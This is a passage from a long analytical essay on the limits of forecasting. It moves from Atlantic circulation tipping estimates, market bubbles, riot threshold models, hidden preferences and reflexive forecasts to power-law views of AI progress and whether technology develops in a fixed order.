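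That range is narrower than it should be. To calculate it, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated 1,000 histories from their fitted model and re-estimated the date from each. This accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the model is wrong, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms would make the uncertainty larger. The estimate also depends on how many times they subtract the global average. They subtracted it twice because this agreed best with more direct estimates of the circulation since 1957. When they subtracted it once, the best estimate moved to 2123 and the range became 2075 to 2288.

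In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. The method produced a tipping date for every record because it assumes that a tipping point lies ahead.

They then applied the method to other records of the Atlantic. With the same temperature index but different datasets, the estimated date ranged from this century to the 3000s. With other indices, the date could be later than 4700. After accounting for uncertainty in the observations, they got a range from 2050 to infinity.

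Part of the problem is that early sailors took few measurements in the North Atlantic. Dataset compilers have to fill the gaps, and in the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, this makes the variance look too low in the early decades. The variance then appears to rise as real measurements replace the estimates. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, had made a similar objection to a 2021 study by the climate scientist Niklas Boers. They took climate simulations that contained no warning signals, kept only the data that observers would have collected historically, and found apparent warnings.

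Boers also co-wrote the 2024 critique. He and his colleagues think that some measures of slowing down hold up despite the uncertain data, and that the circulation has become less stable. But they reject using this evidence to predict a date for collapse. Their position is methodologically sound, although it gives planners no timescale.

Tests on simulated collapses give conflicting results about how useful the signals are. In 2014, *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* found significant signals 250 years before one collapse, but only after about 550 years of data. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) used 50,000 simulated records in which chance and the speed of change also contributed to the collapse, and found that the standard signals had no skill 200 years ahead. In another simulation, variance and correlation fell before the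 collapse. An alternative signal, described by Herrera-Marín (2026) in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, gave an alarm 77 years before that collapse. In a further set of simulations, the alternative signal preceded all four gradually forced transitions but missed all three rapid collapses caused by chance.

Some researchers still offer dates. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate that the transition will occur around 2064 if current trends persist. This is close to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because both methods extrapolate from records of the same ocean.

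There is much more agreement about the direction. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts who met in June 2026 broadly agreed the circulation will weaken as the climate warms. They disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850, and considered the statistical warning signals "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. A study in April 2026 projected a slowdown of 43% to 59% by 2100, about 60% stronger than the average climate model projects, but outside experts told Live Science (*Nations need to prepare now*) that it is still unclear which projections are most likely.

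A forecast that the circulation will weaken is also different from a forecast that it will collapse. UA.News' *Study records 10% weakening of AMOC in 2004–2026* reports that Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer who has studied the circulation for decades, has over five years raised his estimate of the risk of crossing a critical threshold from a few percent to 50-50. Nobody can check such an estimate against past cases, because no one has observed human-caused warming push an ocean current past such a threshold.

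### Dragon-kings

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that the largest financial crashes, along with some other extreme events, are "dragon-kings", events too large to fit the power law that describes smaller ones, because a separate mechanism produces them. A large earthquake may have no distinctive beginning if it is just a small one that kept going, but a separate mechanism may leave traces before the event.

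In Sornette's account of a market bubble, investors copy one another, so rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. The growth rate itself then grows, which cannot continue for long. His model describes the price *p* at time *t* as

ln *p* = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

The first two terms describe the accelerating rise, and the cosine adds swings that become more frequent as the date t_c approaches. A forecaster fits the curve to past prices to estimate t_c, the most likely end of the bubble. The bubble can also end earlier, or deflate without a crash. The formula has seven adjustable values, so it can fit many price histories without bubbles.

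Sornette's published forecasts of market turning points have had mixed results. In July 2009, he and his colleagues forecast that the rise in Shanghai's stock market would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The market peaked on 4 August and fell by more than 20% that month. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that American shares would rally until about early 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. Instead, the S&P 500 rose by about 26% in 2003.

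For some forecasts, Sornette's group later began publishing a digital fingerprint of the document months before the document itself. This stops anyone from altering a forecast or quietly dropping a failure. But markets often fall after a steep rise, so the formula also has to beat a forecaster who simply expects a fall.

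## Do methods for earthquakes and phase transitions carry over to societies?

Sornette's formula treats a crowd of investors as a physical system near a threshold. One reason to treat whole societies this way is that people can grow more dissatisfied for years without acting on it, much as a locked fault stores strain, and then a small event can set off a huge response. In December 2010, Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in Tunisia, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread across the country, and within a month the president had fled after 23 years in power.

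New technologies can spread suddenly too. Communications of the ACM's *Uncertainty* compares disruptive innovation to an avalanche that sweeps away an old structure of jobs and professions. If the comparison holds, forecasters could work as seismologists do, by measuring strain, counting past events of each size, and estimating the odds of an event without predicting its date. They would need a way to measure social strain and enough similar events to count.

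### A riot with ten people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) explained how a small trigger can have a large effect in a crowd. Suppose there are ten people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and each whole number from 0 to 9 is one person's threshold. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all ten are rioting.

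If the second person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

| Thresholds of the ten people | Average threshold | Number who riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

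The average threshold predicts the outcome poorly. The people in the last row are, on average, the most willing to riot, but none of them will go first. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would probably blame a full riot on a crowd of radicals and a broken window on one troublemaker, even if the two crowds were almost identical.

If a share *r* of a crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(*r*), the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The riot stops growing when F(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly all do when it is just above. This looks very much like a phase transition, but an observer would have to know the spread of thresholds in the crowd very precisely to predict it.

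The rate of riots may be easier to forecast than any one riot. If each gathering of a crowd has a 10% chance of leading to a large riot, a town with one gathering will probably stay quiet, but a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one large riot. The number of racial disorders in an American city between 1961 and 1968 depended mainly on the size of its Black population, and local conditions seemed to matter little. Granovetter suggested that this could be partly because larger populations had more incidents that could spread.

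That is close to a hazard forecast, but the rate holds only while people's thresholds stay the same. A harsh police response can raise them, and news of a successful protest elsewhere can lower them, so last decade's rate may not apply in this decade.

The model also assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. They used Granovetter's critical case, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without these errors, about a quarter of the riots in crowds of 100 reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With them, every riot reached everyone within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and brought the number of rioters up to the next person's threshold.

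This result helps people who forecast direction, because in a big enough crowd someone eventually fills the gap, even though the timing depends on chance. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation even faster, within ten steps. Crowds of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before, even after 100 steps. A technology whose course depends on a handful of firms is more like the crowd of ten. Individual errors also made some crowds harder to predict, because riots that would otherwise have been certain to fail for lack of people willing to start sometimes took off.

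### Hidden preferences

Geologists can measure strain along a fault with satellites. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why political strain is much harder to measure. He distinguishes the preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the one they express in public. Under a repressive government, people weigh the punishment for open opposition against the discomfort of pretending to support the government, and most pretend while the opposition looks weak.

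As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes safer, so some people stop pretending to support the government, which makes the opposition look larger still. This is Granovetter's cascade, except that people have good reason to hide their thresholds. A small shock can therefore bring down a government that has overwhelming support in public.

Kuran cites well-informed people with much at stake who failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told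 an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

Afterwards, such revolutions seem inevitable. Once it is safe to complain, people reveal grievances they had kept to themselves, and historians can use these to support almost any explanation. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that chance played no part in the outbreak of the French Revolution, although his own research showed that Louis XVI had no idea it was coming. A forecaster who learns from history books will therefore overestimate how visible the warning signs were.

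Kuran made the same argument about Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991) and predicted that revolutions would go on surprising the world. This prediction is hard to test because researchers usually learn what people privately wanted only after a revolution. If a country stays quiet, they can't easily tell whether its people are content or afraid. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran extended the argument to the Arab Spring, Brexit and Donald Trump's election. The argument seems weaker for Brexit, because voters risked little by telling pollsters their view and many polls had shown a close race.

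Still, the argument raises a serious problem for forecasting political upheaval with the methods of the last two sections. Even a test for critical slowing down needs an accurate record of the system's state, and people who are afraid will not provide one. The problem is less severe for technology, since prices, sales and computing power are much easier to observe than private loyalties.

### Parallel worlds in a music market

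Nobody can rerun the launch of a product to see whether it would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) with a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

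Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their choices gave a rough measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between the final charts came from chance and from people influencing one another.

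The worlds produced different hits. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th among the independent listeners but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. The second layout made the results more unequal and less predictable.

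In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. Someone who understood social influence could have predicted that a few songs would take a large share of the downloads, but not which ones. Market research could not have identified the winners either, because similar listeners choosing from the same songs produced different charts.

Music Lab is better evidence about competition between similar products, such as two apps that do much the same thing, than about technologies with a large advantage. The songs were free, and a listener lost little by picking a mediocre one. A machine that does a job at a tenth of the cost has a far larger advantage over its rivals than one unknown song has over another, so its success need not be luck. But Salganik and his colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where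 advertising and reviews add to it.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) tested whether social forecasts fail simply because researchers have too little data. It reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with almost 13,000 variables from the child's birth to age nine.

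The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, the main caregiver had lost a job, or the caregiver had taken job training. Teams could see the results for half of the families and had to predict the rest. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

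The scores measured how much a team's predictions reduced the average squared error compared with guessing the average for every family. A perfect prediction would score 1, and guessing the average would score 0. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A basic statistical model did almost as well using four variables chosen by researchers who knew the field.

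This is strong evidence that rich data and clever methods do not make individual lives predictable. It is much weaker evidence that aggregates are unpredictable. Suppose 6% of families face eviction and a forecaster cannot tell which ones. Among 10,000 unrelated families, the number facing eviction will rarely differ from 600 by more than 50. That estimate can help a city plan its shelters, even though it is of little use to any one family.

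But a recession would raise the risk for every family at once, and the Challenge did not test whether anyone could foresee such a change. The teams learned from some families and made predictions about others who lived through the same years, so the teams already knew roughly what the averages would be. A forecaster of technology has to predict the future average without data from that period.

### Popper's objections

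The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. He mainly opposed the idea that history follows laws of development, a belief he associated above all with Marxism.

Popper objected that a trend is not a law. A law of physics holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend only describes what has happened in one place over one period. He accepted that trends are real and that people can often explain them. However, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and he thought believers in historical laws failed to imagine how those conditions might change.

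Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about AI progress, uses the airspeed record to illustrate progress that levels off. The official record for jet aircraft rose from about 600 miles an hour in 1945 to nearly 2,200 in 1976, and nobody has broken it since. The record has stood because few customers wanted to pay for anything faster, not because engineers had reached a physical limit on speed.

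Popper's objection still allows some forecasts from trends. Seismologists trust a region's past earthquake rate because they have good reason to think the plates will keep moving. Forecasting technology from structural forces relies on the same kind of argument, since those forces are supposed to keep the trend going. The forecaster must then show that the forces will last, and a profit motive or a government subsidy can disappear much faster than plate motion.

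Popper's other objection is that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. They can't predict this because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it.

That argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can know a lot about an invention before anyone makes it. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, worked out in 1824 that the temperatures a heat engine operates between limit its efficiency. In modern terms, any engine that takes in heat at 100°C and gives it off at 20°C, including one not yet designed, can turn at most 21% of that heat into work.

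Prerequisites can be foreseeable too. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 8 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres a second, the rocket must start at e², or about 7.4, times its final mass, so about 86% of its starting mass must be fuel, even before allowing for gravity and air resistance. Tsiolkovsky knew roughly what the engines of the rocket that launched Sputnik 54 years later would have to do, although he could not have designed them.

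Nuclear weapons support Popper's objection better. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Researchers discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and the first atomic bombs followed in 1945. No analysis of incentives in 1933 could have revealed that fission was possible. Popper's objection is therefore strongest when a forecast depends on a scientific discovery that nobody has made, and weaker when the science is known and the remaining work is engineering.

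Popper accepted conditional forecasts. He thought that economists, for example, could test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. He would have allowed the claim that firms will adopt a technology if it gets cheap enough.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Better data cannot remove every limit on prediction. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where tiny differences in the ball's path grow so quickly that no intelligence could predict where it will go after more than a few bounces. Weather forecasts fail after about ten days, although long-run averages remain useful. Markets are even harder to predict, because traders look for patterns and act on them. If shares reliably rose on Fridays, people would buy on Thursdays until the pattern disappeared.

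A forecast is reflexive if people's response to it changes the outcome. Popper named this the Oedipus effect, after the mythical king whose parents abandoned him as a baby because of a prophecy and so helped it come true. A forecast can also prevent what it describes, as when a warning about an epidemic persuades people to stay at home and fewer of them fall ill.

The best-known example in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry then adopted it as a target.

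A new generation of chips needs better machines, chemicals and design software at about the same time. No supplier wants to spend heavily on a product that is ready years before the others. From the early 1990s, industry groups published roadmaps that set out what each part of the industry would have to achieve and when. A supplier could then invest expecting the others to keep to the schedule, and a chip maker that fell behind could expect to lose customers. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

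This makes the long success of Moore's law harder to interpret, because some of its regularity came from people working to a schedule rather than from technology advancing at its own pace. But the schedule could not produce progress by itself. Intel had hoped its Pentium 4 design would eventually reach about 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it gave up on even a 4-gigahertz version, as heat made higher speeds increasingly impractical. Clock speeds largely stopped rising, although engineers kept fitting more transistors on a chip because that was still physically possible.

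An experiment with another online music market found a similar limit. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed 12,207 participants false download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular and the most popular look the least. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs tended to recover in the long run. A false forecast can therefore change an outcome substantially, but it affects songs of similar quality more than songs that are clearly better.

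People's reactions to a forecast (reflexivity) affect its date and direction differently. If everyone believes a technology is coming, investment may bring it sooner, making the forecast direction more reliable but the original date less reliable. If a forecast frightens people enough to regulate or abandon a technology, even the direction may change.

### Avalanche statistics and AI progress

Some recent writers apply the physics more directly. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey argues that people who forecast AI progress, usually by fitting a curve to past progress, may be studying the wrong object and should first look at the sizes of the individual jumps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits such a curve to the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

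If the jumps follow a bell curve, there is a typical jump and fitting a trend makes sense. If they follow a power law, as avalanches do in the sandpile model, there is no typical size. Rare, very large jumps could then account for most of the progress, and a smooth curve through the past would say little about the next one. Runchey does not claim to know which is true. He sets out four requirements for a test:

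1. At least a few hundred jumps, since several other distributions look like a power law in small samples.
2. A wide range of sizes, with the largest jumps at least 100 to 1,000 times the smallest.
3. Jumps that come from the same kind of process.
4. A measure of size that means the same thing throughout the record.

He then considers three possible sources of data, and none meets all four.

| Possible record | Number of events | Main problem |
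|---|---|---|
| New best scores on AI tests | Thousands | Gains shrink as scores approach 100%, so their size depends partly on the test |
| Gains from each doubling of training computation | About 25 to 30 since around 2010 | Too few events, and the design of AI systems changed along the way |
| Major new abilities that reach the public | About a dozen | No agreed measure of how much each one mattered |

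Nobody has shown that jumps in AI progress follow a power law. The wider claim that innovation follows a power law is no better supported. The column in Communications of the ACM reports that experts believe the number of innovations adopted by communities of size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*², but it offers no data.

Curve-fitting could still work even if the jumps followed a power law. Suppose the frequency of jumps of size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*k*). If *k* is above 2, the jumps have a finite average, so a forecaster can estimate the average rate of progress from a long enough record. With *k* = 3.5, the largest of 100 jumps makes up only about a twentieth of the total. If *k* is 2 or less, an ideal power law has no finite average. With *k* = 1.5, the total of a great many jumps is on average only about twice the largest one.

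Runchey gives a power-law exponent of roughly one to three for systems that behave like the sandpile, and the two ends of that range have opposite implications for forecasting. Real systems also have a largest possible event, which keeps the average finite. Forecasts about AI depend on whether anything sets the long-run total, as plate motion does for earthquakes. Steady growth in computing power might do so, if the record is long enough to measure its effect.

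The choice of units matters too. Suppose an AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and so on, with one gain between 1 and 2 hours, one between 2 and 4, and one between 4 and 8. That spacing fits a power law with *k* = 1, although the growth is neither surprising nor irregular. A fair test would have to use the yearly percentage gain, which here is always 100%.

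Another of Runchey's essays applies Sornette's bubble formula to the time horizon. He likes the formula because its forecasts can be shown wrong in several ways, some of them before the predicted date. He complains that METR's curve has no such conditions, but a curve with a stated margin of error also fails if new results fall too far outside that margin. Runchey acknowledges that METR's record is too short to estimate the bubble formula's seven values.

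He also raises Sornette's idea of dragon-kings, extreme events with a different cause from smaller ones. If a transformative advance in AI came from a mechanism that has not yet operated, even a complete record of past jumps would include none caused by that mechanism.

A power law alone is weak evidence of avalanches, so a test would also have to show whether advances in AI set off further advances, as one toppling cell topples others in the sandpile model. Researchers could trace which new methods made others possible and how far each chain spread. Even real sand has not always followed the model. When physicists tested sandpiles around 1990, they found that large piles tended to shed sand in big slides of roughly similar size.

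## Does technology develop in a fixed order?

Some inventions make others possible. If enough inventions depend on earlier ones, technology may have to develop in a particular order, and a forecaster could know that order without knowing who will make each invention or when.

In October 2025, Barnett and colleagues claimed that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compared humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if barriers delay it.

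Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training their systems. Their essay ends with a job advertisement. They gain financially if people think automation is inevitable, so their evidence deserves a careful check, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

Their claim combines forecasts of a technology's kind, its order and its form, and each could fail separately. In 1850, someone might have felt sure that people would find a way to send speech along a wire, but still have been wrong about whether the telephone would come before the light bulb, or whether callers would turn a dial or ask an operator.

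### Prerequisites

The economist Robert Heilbroner had defended a more cautious version of the claim decades earlier. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he argued that a society must pass through the age of hand-powered mills before it can reach the age of steam power, and through the age of electricity before it can reach the age of nuclear power. He noted that technology seems to make few sudden leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700.

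His reasons for expecting this were that people can't use knowledge that nobody has yet, and that they also need the industrial skill to apply it. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven device in ancient times, but it was an expensive toy. A useful steam engine required large iron cylinders with accurate dimensions, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries then had to change their products to suit the new machine, which took capital that built up slowly.

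Heilbroner concluded that the general level of technology may follow a sequence, but that societies influence where they apply it. Interchangeable parts, for example, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country. They succeeded in America, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions.

Prerequisites also leave the order of inventions partly open. Suppose ten inventions form two chains of five, and each invention requires only the one before it in its chain. The prerequisites rule out all but 252 of about 3.6 million possible orders, but people can still finish either chain before starting the other.

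This freedom matters when one chain is dangerous and the other protects against it. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Likewise, tools for attacking computers need not come before tools for defending them. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, wants people to deliberately speed up protective technologies, an approach called differential technological development. His main example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. The example shows that people can make a technology arrive sooner, but only once its prerequisites exist.

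Barnett and colleagues also think that inventions follow quickly when their prerequisites are in place. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

This is a single example, and its two-year gap starts when the last prerequisite arrived. The other prerequisites depended on decisions that could have gone differently. Drago mentions that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, funded by donors who did not expect a return. Other people might have taken the same steps a little later, but we can't infer that from the two-year gap.

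The theory also risks circular reasoning, because when an invention comes late, a historian can nearly always find a missing prerequisite. The long wait for steam engines after Hero's toy doesn't count against the theory if the explanation is that Hero's era lacked precise metalworking. That explanation may well be correct, but it would be more convincing if someone could list the prerequisites beforehand.

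### Inventions made more than once

Much of the evidence for a fixed order comes from inventions that several people made independently. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for making aluminium, and neither knew of the other. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

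The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled 148 such cases in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist and do not depend on any single inventor, but that nobody can know them in advance. Nuclear fission is a good example of the last point.

The best-known version of this idea comes from Robert Merton, also a sociologist, who suggested in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person, and that single discoveries are the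 exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton also pointed out that people had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery for at least a century and a half.

Merton's condition about attention weakens the case for a fixed order. He thought that social needs, as well as developments within science, direct attention towards particular problems. Different discoveries could therefore become inevitable in two societies that have the same knowledge but different needs.

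### Inventions that nobody made

Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that even a long list of shared inventions shows only that independent discovery is possible, not how often it happens, because nobody compiled the list from a complete set of ideas. Such lists also can't include inventions that people could have made but never did.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, about 37% of the apples have one hand on them, 26% have more than one, and 37% have none. Someone who looked only at the picked apples would find that more than one person had reached for 42% of them, and might conclude that the apples were bound to be picked, although more than a third would still be on the tree.

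The same reasoning works for other numbers. If each possible invention has an average of λ independent finders, and the finders are spread at random, the share that nobody finds is e^(−λ). Among the inventions that somebody does find, the share with more than one finder is

1 − λ ÷ (e^λ − 1)

Two counts of multiples give very different values for this share. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, drawn from a Wikipedia timeline. He found multiple efforts for 105 of them, counting serious failed attempts and workable descriptions that nobody built. For 72, at least two efforts succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

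Clancy looked instead for studies that cover nearly all the ideas in a field. In structural biology, researchers normally deposit each protein structure in a shared database before they publish, so the database shows when two teams have worked on the same one. About 2.9% of proteins had multiple independent discoveries between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate of about 2.5% per project. American patent officials issued 1,329 decisions on rival claims to the same invention between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the patents from a similar period.

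| What is counted | Share found more than once | Average finders per possible idea (λ) | Possible ideas that nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | 2.9% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Major inventions, successes and near-successes | 38% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Major inventions, any multiple effort | 55% | 1.4 | 24% |

The last column is not a real estimate of the share of ideas humanity has missed, because the formula assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find and that people keep looking after someone has succeeded. In practice, most people stop when they hear that a rival has succeeded, so many potential second finders never appear in the data. The true share of missed ideas could be much lower. But even with the high rate among Potter's inventions, there could be many other inventions that nobody made.

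Potter's list also consists of inventions that became famous, which probably explains much of the gap between the two counts, because important problems attract more people. Clancy finds the same pattern in structural biology, where the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

The difference becomes large over a few decades. Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and each year somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it. The chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If the idea looks important and the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that it is still unpublished falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is fairly secure but that the branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere.

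Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards may be the most vulnerable to being missed, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes some ideas of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of independent discovery by more than one person is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he did not separate these ideas from inventions that people already wanted.

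Wars have separated groups of scientists, providing a rough test of whether technology develops in a fixed order. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics of papers on the two sides moved further apart each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

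Yet the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of American work. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important results, which would fit Clancy's picture of a secure trunk. But these results may also have been crossing the Iron Curtain all along, in which case we can learn little about independent discovery from the comparison.

### Societies that developed apart

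Societies that were separated for longer should give a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been separated from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, bureaucracies and professional armies. They take this as evidence that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare it to how octopuses and people separately evolved very similar eyes.

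The similarities are striking, but there are few truly separate histories to compare, because ideas travelled between Europe, Asia and Africa for thousands of years. The differences between societies also need to be counted. Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of the essay, points out that Europeans ran seafaring empires while the Aztecs remained relatively local. Drago makes the same complaint about the comparison with evolution, since spiders have eight eyes and people have two, and both survive.

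Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised roads, including one more than 60 miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago thinks this explanation is insufficient, because people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

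The wheel is a less decisive counterexample than Drago suggests. People in the Americas invented it independently, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but they used it in toys and not for transport. This supports Heilbroner's distinction between discovering a machine and adopting it as a technology. Adoption usually matters more to a forecaster, because an invention has to be adopted before it can transform an economy.

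Some societies also lost technologies they had. The Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody is known to have made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. People lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Elsewhere, states and complex bureaucracies never arose on their own, and people found different ways to coordinate.

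A defender of the fixed order could answer that all of these technologies were eventually adopted. Mexico City, for example, is now full of cars. Drago objects that this makes the claim impossible to refute, like any forecast of an endpoint without a date. Mexico also got its cars through contact with other societies, so their presence there doesn't show whether its people would have invented them.

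He finds a similar problem with a narrower version of the claim, that technologies with an overwhelming advantage will arrive whatever people do. If one fails to appear, a defender can say that its advantage was too small. A defender can fix this by naming a technology in advance, showing that its prerequisites exist and that many people want it, and setting a deadline. For example, a technology with a 10% chance of arriving each year has about an 88% chance of arriving within 20 years. Barnett and colleagues do not set a deadline.

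Drago also thinks that people who believe in inevitability behave as if they don't. Marx held that revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to revolt, and Mechanize is recruiting engineers to bring about automation it calls inevitable. This criticism is unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who say that people can hasten automation or wait for others to start it. Their recruiting makes sense if automation is inevitable but its timing isn't fixed.

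Still, the belief that technology follows a fixed course may help make it do so, much as chip makers' belief in Moore's law helped make the law hold. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who doubt that technology drives history but think that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. If engineers join an effort because they think it will succeed without them, they make it more likely to succeed.

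### Decisive moments and the ability to choose

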